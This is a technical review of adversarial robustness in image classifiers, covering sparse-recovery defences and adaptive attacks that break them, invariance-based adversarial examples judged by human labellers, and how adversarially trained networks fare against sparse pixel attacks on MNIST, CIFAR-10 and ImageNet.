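| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 99.0% | 0.0% | 72.8% |
| MNIST, JSMA, 10 pixels | 98.7% | 83.9% | 95.3% |
| MNIST, JSMA, 30 pixels | 98.7% | 41.0% | 86.1% |
| MNIST, JSMA, 55 pixels | 98.7% | 31.1% | 77.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 87.8% | 0.0% | 85.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, JSMA, 10 pixels | 88.5% | 71.0% | 86.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, JSMA, 30 pixels | 88.5% | 24.8% | 83.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, JSMA, 55 pixels | 88.5% | 16.5% | 80.2% |
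| ImageNet, toaster patch | 76.4% | 12.0% | 59.7% |

The correction undoes much of the damage, even when the attack changes far more than the single pixel for which a unique answer is certain. The most impressive result is against the Carlini-Wagner attack on Fashion-MNIST, where the correction restores all but about two points of accuracy. However, this attack looks for the smallest change that works, so its images usually end up only just on the wrong side of the decision boundary, and almost any disturbance in a helpful direction will push them back. Bafna and colleagues also helped the defence by telling the algorithm how many pixels the attack had changed in each image, a number that a real defender would have to guess.

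JSMA was a weak attack. After it had changed 10 pixels, the uncorrected MNIST network still classified 83.9% of images correctly. Schott and colleagues needed a median of only nine pixels to fool their ordinary network, using only its predicted labels. The two networks differ, but probably not enough to explain such a gap. Accuracy under JSMA even rose slightly at the end, from 29.9% at 50 pixels to 31.1% at 55.

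The correction works better on clothing than on digits. At 55 pixels, accuracy after correction is 8 points below clean accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and 21 points below on MNIST. Pictures of clothing have larger areas of even brightness, so 35 waves may describe them better than 40 describe a pen stroke. Bafna and colleagues don't test this explanation.

The patch experiment needed a different algorithm. A patch has to be about 80 pixels across to fool a network on a 224-by-224 photograph, so it covers about 5,000 pixels, a tenth of the image. The recovery method can't correct that many, and large photographs aren't sparse enough for it anyway. Bafna and colleagues suggest correcting large images block by block, as JPEG compresses them, but this works only if the corrupted pixels are spread over many blocks.

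Because the patch corrupts only one place in the image, Bafna et al. had the algorithm try each square position, run IHT as if only the pixels in that square could be corrupt, and pick the position that leaves the rest of the image sparsest. They tested this on 700 ImageNet photographs with a standard ResNet-50 that hadn't been trained on compressed images. The correction reduced the share of patched photographs classified as "toaster" from 85.7% to 4.7%. It restored accuracy only to 59.7%, perhaps because the square also covers part of the object, or because the algorithm sometimes picks the wrong square.

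### The attack through the whole pipeline

Bafna and colleagues considered an attacker who knows about the correction step and looks for an image that IHT "repairs" into an adversarial one. They doubted that this was practical because they believed the defence was non-differentiable, which would leave a gradient attack with no gradient to follow. In case such an attack was possible, they proposed starting IHT from random vectors instead of zeros. The repaired image would then vary from run to run, and since they expected only a few adversarial examples near the original, it would usually not be adversarial. They left the randomisation out of their experiments, saying that no existing attack targeted their defence.

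In their study of thirteen defences, Tramèr and colleagues tested the first argument and found it wrong. Every operation in IHT is a matrix multiplication, a subtraction, or a selection of the largest entries. As long as a small change to the image doesn't alter which entries are selected, the whole procedure is linear, so it has a usable gradient. To compute it, they only had to rewrite the correction step in a software library that computes gradients automatically.

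They then ran the Carlini-Wagner ℓ0 attack on the correction step and the network together, with 500 steps of gradient descent before each decision about which pixels to freeze. The attack had to change a median of 14.8 pixels. Carlini and Wagner had reported 15 for an undefended network, so by this measure the defence did not help. They used the quick version of the attack, which accepts any wrong label. Trying each wrong label separately would have taken about ten times as long and found smaller changes.

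The comparison is with a published figure for a different network, and that figure varies. Croce and Hein got a median of 44 pixels with the same attack on their own ordinary MNIST network. But this uncertainty doesn't rescue the defence, since 14.8 is no higher than either number. It is also far below the 55 pixels at which Bafna and colleagues had reported 77.7% accuracy. (At 25 pixels the weaker Pointwise attack left 45% of images correctly classified in a separate test by Tramèr and colleagues, which fits with a median of about 15 for a stronger one.)

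The 55-pixel result looked suspicious from the start because *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already described changes to a median of 25 pixels that made people read a different digit. A defence can't be expected to recover the original digit from an image that no longer shows it.

Tramèr and colleagues don't analyse how their adversarial images get through the correction, but the algorithm has an obvious weakness. Forty smooth waves can't reproduce the sharp edge of a pen stroke, so even a clean digit differs from the waves at many pixels. IHT treats the $t$ largest differences as the attacker's changes. If the real changes are a little smaller than the differences along the edges, the algorithm will alter the edges and leave the attack in place. JSMA and the original Carlini-Wagner attack weren't designed to find such changes, but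 an attack that follows the gradient through IHT can find them.

Tramèr and colleagues didn't attack a randomised version, but there are good reasons to doubt that randomising would have helped much. By the recovery theorem, each pass at least halves the influence of the starting point. If recovery works as promised, runs from different starting points therefore give similar images, and little randomness remains to confuse the attacker. If it doesn't, the theorem's guarantee is lost. An attacker can also average the gradient over many random starts, as Tramèr and colleagues did with the random latents in Li's classifier. The paper also gives no evidence for the assumption that adversarial examples are few and isolated. An attacker can push the image further past the decision boundary until nearly every random start leads to the wrong label.

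Deliberately making IHT non-differentiable, for example by rounding its output, would also be a weak fix. Tramèr and colleagues leave that case as an exercise, but the attack that works against a classifier that rounds its input should work here too.

None of this contradicts the recovery theorem. The attack worked on images that aren't exactly sparse, at a size where the proof gives no guarantee, and it aimed to change the label, which the theorem doesn't cover.

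### Extending the idea to other norms

Dhaliwal and Hambrook (2020), in *Compressive Recovery Defense*, extend the same framework to ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. They keep the network and the compression but replace IHT with other recovery algorithms. For ℓ0 and ℓ2 attacks they use basis pursuit, which finds the coefficients with the smallest ℓ1 norm that are consistent with the received image. The ℓ1 norm again stands in for ℓ0, and the problem is convex, so standard solvers can find the best answer. For ℓ∞ attacks they use a related method, the Dantzig selector, with an extra constraint of their own. For each case they prove a recovery guarantee that holds regardless of how the attacker produced the change.

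Guarantees for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ can only limit the error to some multiple of the attacker's budget, while in ℓ0 the few corrupted pixels can be separated from the few waves. Brightening every pixel by 0.3, for example, is an ℓ∞ change of 0.3, and as long as no pixel reaches the limit of 1, it alters exactly one DCT coefficient, by 8.4. The result is an ordinary sparse image, so no algorithm can tell from that image alone whether someone has brightened it. An ℓ2 attacker can do the same on a smaller scale by adding the whole budget to a single wave. Bafna and colleagues had pointed out that good recovery is impossible when the only limit on the corruption is its ℓ∞ size.

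In practice, the framework also requires the defender to know which kind of attack to expect, in order to choose the recovery algorithm. *Compressive Sensing Based Adaptive Defence Against Adversarial Images* (Gupta, Chattopadhyay and Yadav, 2021) tries to remove this requirement with CAD, a system that chooses among four recovery methods. CAD tries a method, subtracts the recovered image, and scores the method by whether the remainder fits the kind of attack it is meant for. A remainder with a few large values, for instance, suggests an ℓ0 attack. CAD tries higher-scoring methods more often and finally uses the best one.

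Gupta and colleagues compare CAD's accuracy on MNIST with the published figures for Dhaliwal and Hambrook's defence. Against an iterative ℓ∞ attack much like PGD, CAD was 99.7% accurate and the older defence 74.7%. Against Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, CAD was 86.5% accurate and the older defence 92.4%.

These numbers are even harder to trust than the original ones. Gupta and colleagues again made their adversarial images by attacking the network without the recovery step, a year after Tramèr and colleagues had shown what that leaves out. CAD's accuracy under PGD was 99.75%, higher than its 98.45% on clean images. An attack that leaves the system more accurate than no attack doesn't measure its robustness. Gupta and colleagues argue that CAD doesn't mask gradients because repeated steps beat a single step and unlimited changes always succeed. These results rule out two of the usual warning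 signs, but they don't replace an attack through the recovery step. The paper also argues that CAD's random choice of method, and if necessary a random starting point, would make it hard to reverse engineer, which is nearly the same argument Bafna and colleagues had made.

The theory behind CAD defines an ℓ0 attack as one that changes few coefficients, while the attacks in this field change few pixels. Changing a single pixel alters nearly all the coefficients, so the ℓ0 guarantee doesn't cover even a one-pixel attack. It also doesn't cover JSMA, which Gupta and colleagues use as their ℓ0 test.

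The comparison with CAD doesn't involve any new attack on Dhaliwal and Hambrook's defence, so it doesn't show how that defence would fare against an attack that included the recovery step. Basis pursuit is unlikely to be much of an obstacle to such an attack, because its solvers repeat simple steps, as IHT does, and an attacker can compute a gradient through those steps or replace them with an approximation.

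Newer defences of this type undergo stricter tests. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) describes a defence that splits an image into frequency components to find and suppress patches, and evaluates it against three kinds of adaptive attack. One follows the gradient of the complete defended model, as Tramèr and colleagues' attack on IHT did, and another targets the module that detects the attacked region.

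## When changing a few pixels changes the true label

A robustness test scores a classifier against the label of the original image, which is fair only if the attack doesn't change the true label. A 3 and a 5 differ mainly in the position of one short stroke, so an attacker who can change 20 or 30 pixels can sometimes turn a 3 into a 5. A classifier that still predicts 3 is then wrong, but the usual test counts it as correct.

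### Two opposite mistakes

In their comparison of ABS, Binary-ABS, the sparse Fourier defence and PGD-trained networks, Tramèr and colleagues separate two ways a classifier can fail. Let $f$ be the classifier and $\mathcal O$ an "oracle" that gives the label a person would give, or $\bot$ if the image shows no recognisable digit. Start from an image $x$ that the classifier gets right, and let $x^*$ be an altered version within the budget, so that $\|x^* - x\| \le \varepsilon$. Then $x^*$ is

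$$\text{a sensitivity example if } f(x^*) \neq f(x),$$

$$\text{an invariance example if } f(x^*) = f(x) \text{ and } \mathcal O(x^*) \notin \{\mathcal O(x), \bot\}.$$

Sensitivity examples are the ordinary adversarial examples. Their definition doesn't use the oracle, because it assumes that no change within the budget alters the true label. When that assumption is false, an invariance example can occur, in which the changed image shows a different digit but the classifier's prediction stays the same.

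The term comes from *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), which puts no limit on the size of the change. Tramèr and colleagues add the limit because the attack is trivial without it. An attacker could take any unaltered 8 that the classifier misclassifies as a 3 and present it as a heavily edited 3.

Whether a budget is too large depends on the image. Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that turns $x$ into a different digit. If $\varepsilon$ is at least $\varepsilon^*(x)$, a classifier can be robust on $x$ only by mislabelling some image within the budget. For example, suppose changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, and the budget is 25 pixels. To count as robust on that 3, a classifier must still label the changed image a 3, even though it is now a 5.

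Lowering the budget to 19 pixels avoids this, but the test then misses some harmless changes. Forty specks of dust in the corners don't stop the image being a 3, but they exceed the budget, so a classifier can pass the test and still be fooled by them. No single pixel budget allows every harmless change while excluding every change that alters the true label.

This problem is hard to avoid by choosing a better measure of distance. Suppose we had a measure under which any two images of the same digit were closer to each other than to any image of another digit. We could then classify every image perfectly by storing one example of each digit and picking the nearest. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

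### Making a new digit from a few pixels

To find small changes that alter the digit, they borrow strokes from other training images. For a given original, the ℓ0 method works like this:

1. Take the training images of every other digit, leaving out the 20% that are least typical. Make copies rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 6 pixels, sheared by up to 20% and resized by up to 50%.
2. Find the copy that differs from the original in the fewest pixels.
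3. Mark the pixels where the two differ by more than 0.5, and group them into clusters.
4. Apply every possible combination of clusters to the original. Three clusters give eight candidates.
5. Score each candidate with a generative model of digits, which estimates how plausible it is as an example of the new digit, and use the scores to choose one.

The aim is to apply the fewest clusters that still change the digit. In one example, an 8 and its closest 3 differ in three clusters, but only one is needed to turn the 8 into a convincing 3. Another combination also gives a 3 but needlessly changes extra pixels to lengthen the bottom stroke, and a third combination leaves the image an 8. Removing the unnecessary clusters halves the number of changed pixels on average.

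The ℓ∞ method is simpler. It moves each pixel as far as the budget allows towards its value in an aligned image of a chosen digit. For example, it moves a 1 towards a 7 or a 4. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the budget.

Tramèr and colleagues made these images without using any classifier, because human labels are expensive and they wanted one set that they could use on every model. The images are therefore not the worst case for any particular model, and someone attacking a single classifier could probably find more such images.

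### What forty people read

Tramèr and colleagues made ℓ0 examples from 100 random test digits and asked 40 people to classify them. Each person labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who judged the image agreed on a digit other than the original.

By the published count, 55 of the 100 images changed label. The successful changes altered a median of 25 pixels and a mean of 25.9. All the human labellers gave the same label to 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on each of the other two.

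The paper also reports that people kept the original label on 34 images and reached no consensus on 18. Those two counts and the 55 add up to 107, so they can't be separate parts of the same 100 images. The 2019 version, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, gives 48 changed labels in its text, which brings the total to 100, but 55% in its table. Probably 48 images met the 70% rule, and a new digit was the most common answer for 55. The 2019 figures for ℓ∞ differ in the same way, with 14 changed labels in the text and 21% in the table.

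The panel was also small for the number of images. Forty people each judged 50 altered digits, for a total of 2,000 judgements. That is between five and ten per image, depending on how many images were in the pool, so one or two people could decide whether an image passed the 70% rule.

Neither problem much affects the conclusion about budgets. Half of the successful changes needed 25 pixels or fewer, so at that budget roughly a quarter of the test digits can become a different digit. A classifier that always agreed with people would score no more than about 75% in the usual robustness test. The true ceiling is lower because the search doesn't find every small change.

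Twenty-five pixels is therefore about the largest ℓ0 budget at which robust accuracy on MNIST is still meaningful, and even there a score near 100% would be a bad sign. Some digits can change within that budget. One published example turns a 3 into a 5 with 20 pixels, and according to the 2019 version, some pairs of digits are easier to convert than others. The 12-pixel budget at which Schott and colleagues tested ABS is much safer, at about half the median. But their median distance of 36 pixels for Binary-ABS is well into the range where many digits can change.

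*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) introduced JSMA, which fooled an MNIST network by changing 32 pixels on average. In the paper's 349-person study, most people could still read digits with 112 changed pixels. This seemed more reassuring than later findings, but JSMA chooses pixels for their effect on a network, not to draw a convincing new digit.

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) compared the two kinds of change on 75 MNIST digits. They altered each digit once with JSMA and once by hand, trying to mislead both people and an ℓ∞-trained network. On average, JSMA changed 4.9% of the pixels (about 38) and the hand edits changed 4.5% (about 35). Each of the 201 participants saw only one version.

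| Images | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95% |
| JSMA | 97% |
| Altered by hand | 3% |

With nearly the same number of changed pixels, people's accuracy was either perfectly normal or close to zero. What changes the digit is where the pixels are, and an ℓ0 budget puts no limit on that. (The hand edits aren't invariance examples, since they had to change the network's answer as well, but they do show that a budget of this size fails to protect the label.)

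In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), 200 people tried to guess the classifier's wrong answers for 100 MNIST digits altered by JSMA, and 89% of them did better than chance. An attack can evidently make a digit look slightly more like another one long before anyone would read it as that other digit.

### How the six classifiers compared

Tramèr and colleagues tested the classifiers on both kinds of example. The first number in each entry is the usual robust accuracy, which is how often the classifier's answer under attack matches the original label. The second is how often the classifier agrees with people, measured only on the invariance examples that changed people's answers.

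| Classifier | ℓ0, 25 pixels | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ∞, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% / 80% | 0% / 33% | 0% / 51% |
| Sparse Fourier | 45% / 38% | 8% / 19%* | 0% / 27%* |
| Binary-ABS | 63% / 47% | 77% / 0% | 60% / 8% |
| ABS | 43% / 58% | 8% / 14% | 0% / 18% |
| ℓ∞-trained | 0% / 56%* | 92% / 0% | 7% / 16%* |
| ℓ2-trained | 40% / 27%* | 1% / 5%* | 0% / 19%* |

An asterisk means that the change is outside the budget the defence was designed for. For example, the ℓ∞ network was trained on changes of up to 0.3, so a change of 0.4 is outside its budget, and so is any ℓ0 attack that flips pixels completely. Tramèr and colleagues don't count such results as breaking the defence, but the network still labels these images differently from people.

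The undefended network, a ResNet-18, matches people's labels most often in every column. The contrast is greatest for Binary-ABS, which at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 has a robust accuracy of 60% but matches people's labels on only 8% of the images that now show another digit.

The design of Binary-ABS explains this. A person can see a new stroke drawn in grey of value 0.4 on a black background, but Binary-ABS rounds the stroke to black before classifying the image. The 2019 version shows pairs of images that people read as different digits but that become identical after rounding, so no classifier that rounds first could tell them apart.

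ABS has a comparable limit in ℓ0. If it always finds the best drawing of each digit, changing $k$ pixels can narrow the gap between two digits' scores by at most $2k$. This bound protects ABS from stray pixels, but it can also keep the prediction fixed when a few pixels change the true label. Suppose the scores for 3 and 5 are 60 apart on an image of a 3, and changing 25 pixels makes people read it as a 5. The gap shrinks by at most 50, so ABS still classifies the image as a 3.

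The sparse Fourier defence probably fails for a related reason. It treats a limited number of pixels that don't fit the broad waves as corruption and removes them, so it is likely to remove a short new stroke too.

Some of these differences rest on very few images. All six ℓ0 percentages match fractions of 55, so the undefended network matched the human label on 44 of 55 images, ABS on 32, the ℓ∞-trained network on 31 and Binary-ABS on 26. The gap between the undefended network and the rest is hard to attribute to chance, but ABS is only one image ahead of the ℓ∞-trained network. The ℓ∞ column at 0.3 is based on only 21 images, and the sparse Fourier defence and ABS also differ by one image there.

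### Does robustness cause the invariance?

Tramèr and colleagues claim that a classifier that is robust within too large a budget must make invariance errors, which follows from the definitions. They also claim that making a classifier more robust makes it ignore meaningful changes more often, even when the budget is small enough that robustness doesn't require this. This second claim doesn't follow from the definitions, so it needs separate evidence.

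The six-model table only weakly supports the second claim. Among the five defended classifiers, the rank correlation between ℓ0 robustness and agreement with people is only about −0.1. The ℓ∞-trained network has no ℓ0 robustness under the 25-pixel attack, yet it agrees with people less often than ABS does. Binary-ABS is the most robust of the five and ranks third in agreement.

The robustness figures are uncertain because the ℓ0 test used only the Pointwise attack, which tends to overestimate robustness. The 45% reported for the sparse Fourier defence is particularly doubtful, since a later attack through the whole defence needed to change a median of only 14.8 pixels. That defence seems to have been invariant to real strokes without being robust to an attacker, so a model can agree poorly with people even if it isn't robust.

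The comparison also depends on the choice of undefended baseline. In the 2019 version, the undefended classifier agreed with people on 54% of the ℓ0 examples, slightly less often than ABS and the ℓ∞-trained network did. The baseline in the 2020 table is a ResNet-18 that scores 80%, while the scores of the five defended models are unchanged. Against the earlier baseline, ABS and the ℓ∞-trained network would have looked no more invariant than an undefended network.

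In a better test, which changed only the budget, Tramèr and colleagues trained one series of networks of the same design with ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4, and another with ℓ1 budgets from 0 to 15 as a stand-in for ℓ0. In the ℓ1 series, robust accuracy under the 25-pixel Pointwise attack rose from 41% at a budget of 5 to 59% at 10 and 65% at 15. But as the budget grew, the networks' outputs on the ℓ0 invariance examples matched the labels people gave less often. The ℓ∞ series showed the same trade-off.

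Excess invariance also extended beyond the training budget, although robustness didn't. The network trained at 0.2 withstood PGD at 0.3 on only 6% of images, yet it was worse than an undefended network at recognising when a change of 0.3 had produced a new digit. Even training at budgets below 0.1 reduced agreement with people. This is good evidence for the second claim on MNIST because the networks differ only in training, but it comes from one small design and a few dozen images.

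A valid proof of robustness can guarantee the wrong label if its budget allows changes that alter the true label. Zhang and colleagues had certified that their network would keep the correct label on at least 87% of test digits under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues ran it on all 100 of their examples at that budget, 37 of which had changed people's answers. The network matched the original labels on 96% and people's labels on 63% (the paper's introduction says 60%), about what it would score if it ignored all 37 changes. On the examples altered by hand, 88% of which had changed people's answers, it agreed with people on 12%.

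### Why MNIST lets a network get away with it

A network can ignore real strokes and still classify ordinary MNIST digits almost perfectly because the images are centred, tidy and nearly black and white. The dataset contains few of the ambiguous digits on which too much invariance would reduce accuracy.

Tramèr and colleagues capture this in a simple model. Each input has a label $z$ of +1 or −1 and two main features. The first is $x_1 = z/2$, and its sign is the true label by definition. The second equals $z$ with probability

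$$\frac{1 + 1/k}{2}$$

and $-z$ otherwise. In the world at large $k$ is big, say 100, so the second feature is right only 50.5% of the time and is nearly useless. Cleaning the data removes unusual inputs and brings $k$ close to 1. At $k = 1.1$ the second feature is right 95% of the time.

A classifier that reads only the second feature now scores 95% on the cleaned data. No ℓ∞ change below 1 can change its answer, because the feature is either 1 or −1 and would have to cross 0. Reading the first feature would be more accurate, but a change of just over 0.5 reverses that feature. Training for robustness to ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.9 therefore favours the second feature. An attacker can then reverse the first feature, which changes the true label, without changing the classifier's answer.

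For MNIST, they suggest the number of bright pixels as an example of such a feature. This number is quite useful for predicting whether a digit is an 8, and an ℓ∞ change of 0.4 hardly affects it, but we don't define an 8 by how much ink it has.

If this is right, showing the network more varied data should help. They trained networks on digits that an attacker first rotated and shifted and then altered within an ℓ∞ budget. As expected, robustness at large budgets became harder to learn, because a shifted digit can come close to a digit of another class. These networks agreed with people more often than networks trained at the same budget without the shifts, but those trained at large budgets still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

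### Training on both kinds of example

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, trained a network on invariance examples. They generated 500 with Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm, had ten people label them, and tested on 100 examples altered by hand. The PGD tests used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Agreement on invariance examples |
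|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0% | 80% |
| PGD examples | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| PGD, then invariance examples | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

The first two rows show the same trade-off in a separately trained pair of networks. PGD training lowered clean accuracy by less than 4 points but agreement with people by 22, so the network hadn't simply become worse at reading digits. Training on both kinds together recovered about 13 of those 22 points but lowered robustness to PGD by about 10. The trade-off remains, but this is a better compromise than training on one kind after the other.

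The human labels were essential. When Rauter and colleagues retrained the ordinary network using the algorithm's labels instead, its accuracy on clean digits fell to 7.9%. Unchecked labels are bound to be wrong often, since the method changes people's answers on only about half its images. Training on invariance examples therefore takes a lot of human labelling, and 500 examples are few compared with the 60,000 digits in the training set.

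### Colour images

Tramèr and colleagues expected the same trade-off to appear beyond MNIST once networks for other images became robust enough. Several studies have since found signs of it on colour images, all using ℓ∞ budgets.

Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, doubled the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget from 8 to 16 on the scale from 0 to 255. Ordinary PGD training at the larger budget lowered clean accuracy from 81.1% to 64.9%. They attribute the drop to conflicting training signals, because at 16 an attack can make a frog look partly like a deer while the training label is still "frog".

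Their remedy trains the network to give the same answer as before when the altered image must stay close to the original on a measure of visual similarity. When the attack can change how the image looks, they instead train it towards a blend of its answers to the original and to a version altered at least as strongly. They report better robustness at both budgets. But the method uses the network's own answers in place of a person's, and a network that is already too invariant would be a poor guide to when the label has changed.

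In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested whether attacks within the standard budget of 8 change an image's true label. They trained a network that reached a record 73.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, then had three people and GPT-4 classify the 2,629 attacked images that fooled it. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7% of the whole test set, no longer matched their labels.

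In 39% of those 727 cases, most of the people gave the same wrong label as the network. The usual test counts these as failures, so a more invariant network would have scored higher by giving different labels from those people. Leaving out all 727 images raises the robust accuracy to 79.5%.

The three people were members of the research team, and CIFAR-10 photographs are so small that some are hard to recognise even before an attack. But people did much better on the clean versions of the same images, so the attack caused most of the difficulty. The study also didn't check for invariance errors among the 7,371 images that the network got right, so it shows how often the assumption about labels fails but not how often the network ignores a real change.

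*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a similar effect at the same budget on CIFAR-100. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of labels, agreed with the model that an attacked image of a house showed a road and that an attacked image of the sea showed a mountain. This evidence is anecdotal and covers only two images, but it fits the larger study.

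These results don't give a pixel limit for colour images. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a change of modest ℓ2 size can cover any small object in a photograph, and give the example of replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple. The same applies to a pixel budget. A 5-by-5 square covers 25 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, which might be enough to hide a distant aeroplane but not to turn a frog that fills the frame into a truck. A budget that preserves the true label of one image could therefore be large enough to change that of another.

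## How adversarially trained classifiers fare against sparse attacks

Classifiers adversarially trained against ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks label fewer than one in five CIFAR-10 test images correctly after a sparse attack changes 20 pixels, about 2% of each image. Networks trained on sparse attacks do much better, though some of their published accuracy figures are too high.

### Sparse-AutoAttack

Most of these figures come from Sparse-AutoAttack, Zhong and Liu's ensemble of the unprojected and projected variants of Sparse-PGD and the random search Sparse-RS. The attacks run in that order, each for up to 10,000 iterations per image and only on images where the earlier attacks failed. An image counts as safe only if all three fail.

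Zhong and Liu based this on AutoAttack, a widely used ensemble of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks that requires no tuning. They left out its momentum, adaptive step size and special loss function because none of them helped in ℓ0. They also left out targeted attacks because one long untargeted run did better with the same amount of computation.

The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with budgets in whole pixels.

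| Training | Clean accuracy | 10 pixels | 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ (four networks) | 84.6–92.4% | 22.6–25.0% | 5.3–6.7% |
| ℓ2 (four networks) | 89.8–95.2% | 30.6–43.8% | 4.9–14.1% |
| ℓ1 (two networks) | 76.2–80.7% | 43.2–45.9% | 16.8–16.9% |
| ℓ0, sAT | 84.5% | 57.4%* | 36.2% |
| ℓ0, sTRADES | 89.8% | 71.6%* | 61.7% |

(An asterisk marks a separate network, trained for the 10-pixel budget. sAT and sTRADES are Zhong and Liu's own training methods.)

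ℓ1 training helps most among the older methods, probably because ℓ1 attacks tend to concentrate their changes in fairly few pixels. In the σ-zero tests by Cinà and colleagues, too, an ℓ1-trained network withstood more changes than an ℓ∞-trained one.

The ranking of ℓ∞-trained and ℓ2-trained networks is less clear, because the networks also differ in design and training data. Two pairs allow a fairer comparison, since the networks in each pair share a design and a training method. In the pair of smaller networks, the ℓ2-trained one was ahead at 10 pixels (30.6% to 25.0%) but behind at 20 (4.9% to 6.7%). In the pair of larger networks, the ℓ2-trained one was ahead at both pixel counts.

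On MNIST, ℓ∞ adversarial training made a network easier to fool with a few changed pixels than an ordinary one, but on CIFAR-10 it helped a little. The training budgets may explain the difference, since the MNIST budget of 0.3 is about ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255.

Duhme and colleagues offer indirect evidence that adversarial training helps against sparse changes. Two attacks built for norms at or near ℓ1 generally had to change more pixels when the network was adversarially trained. But neither attack is designed to minimise the number of pixels changed, so these results are only weak evidence about the fewest pixels needed to fool the network.

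### Photographs and traffic signs

Zhong and Liu also tested larger images, of 224 by 224 pixels. They used 500 test images each from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and GTSRB, a collection of traffic sign photographs.

| Training | ImageNet-100, clean | 200 pixels | Traffic signs, clean | 600 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.0% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.3% |
| PGD0 | 76.0% | 1.8% | 99.8% | 0.0% |
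| sAT | 86.2% | 61.2% | 99.8% | 85.4% |

These budgets are 0.4% and 1.2% of the image. Some of the traffic-sign photographs were originally only 15 pixels across, and Zhong and Liu enlarged them. On such an image, the 600-pixel budget covers less area than three of the original pixels.

### How sAT and sTRADES train

sAT is ordinary adversarial training with Sparse-PGD as the attack. sTRADES puts the same attack into TRADES, a method that minimises

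$$L(x, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big),$$

where $p(x)$ is the list of probabilities that the network gives to the classes. The first term rewards the right answer on the clean image. The second penalises the network for changing its answer under attack, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

The attack runs for only 20 steps per batch of training images. Sparse-RS doesn't work here because a random search finds very little in so few steps. When Zhong and Liu used it for training, the resulting models had almost no robustness.

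For each batch, the trainer picks either the projected or the unprojected gradient at random. This trains the network against both variants without the extra computation of running both on every batch. The attack also restarts after ten iterations, rather than three, without a change in its choice of pixels. It has only 20 steps, so frequent restarts would leave too few to improve any one choice.

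The training budget matters most. Zhong and Liu trained sTRADES networks with different budgets and tested all of them at 20 pixels.

| Training budget | Robust accuracy at 20 pixels |
|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 34.0% |
| 40 pixels | 39.7% |
| 80 pixels | 54.5% |
| 120 pixels | 61.7% |
| 160 pixels | 60.2% |
| 200 pixels | 55.5% |

A 20-step attack rarely finds the best 20 pixels to change, so training at the test budget of 20 pixels exposes the network only to weak attacks. If the attack can change 120 pixels during training, it is more likely to include the ones that matter.

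But 120 pixels are 12% of the image, and an attack that large might sometimes hide the features that distinguish one class from another. Training on such images would teach the network to keep a label that no longer fits. Zhong and Liu don't test for this. The high clean accuracy of sTRADES is only weak evidence against it, since MNIST networks also stayed accurate on clean digits while ignoring real strokes.

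### A network that passes only its own test

Before sAT, the available way to train on sparse attacks was to use PGD0. Zhong and Liu trained such a network with TRADES for a budget of 20 pixels. Its clean accuracy was 90.0%, and its robust accuracy depended almost entirely on the attack:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| SparseFool | 85.1% |
| PGD0 | 61.1% |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 37.9% |
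| Sparse-PGD, projected | 27.3% |
| CornerSearch | 24.1% |
| Sparse-RS | 4.9% |
| Sparse-AutoAttack | 4.5% |

Testing the network with the attack used in its training would give a robust accuracy of 61.1%, almost the same as sTRADES achieves against the full ensemble. Its true robust accuracy is at most 4.5%, slightly worse than that of the ℓ∞-trained networks, which were not trained on sparse attacks.

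### Why random search beats gradients on some networks

On the sAT network, both variants of Sparse-PGD leave about 75% of images correctly classified, while Sparse-RS leaves 36.2%. The ensemble also leaves 36.2%, so including the two gradient attacks does not lower accuracy further. On sTRADES, they lower it by a tenth of a point. Sparse-RS is also stronger than Sparse-PGD on the ℓ∞-trained networks, by a few points, but weaker on the ℓ1-trained and most of the ℓ2-trained ones.

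Zhong and Liu call this gradient masking and attribute it to the non-convex budget, because projecting onto it often moves the attack in a different direction from the gradient. That can't be the whole explanation, since the budget is just as non-convex on the networks where gradient-based attacks outperform the alternatives.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found that on sAT and sTRADES, the gradient's predictions of how much changing a pixel would help the attack were negatively correlated with the true effects (−0.29 and −0.13), so the pixels it ranked highest tended to be poor choices. On these two networks, the gradient also picked the best of a pixel's eight extreme colours no more often than chance (12.5%), compared with 26% to 36% of the time on nine other robust CIFAR-10 networks.

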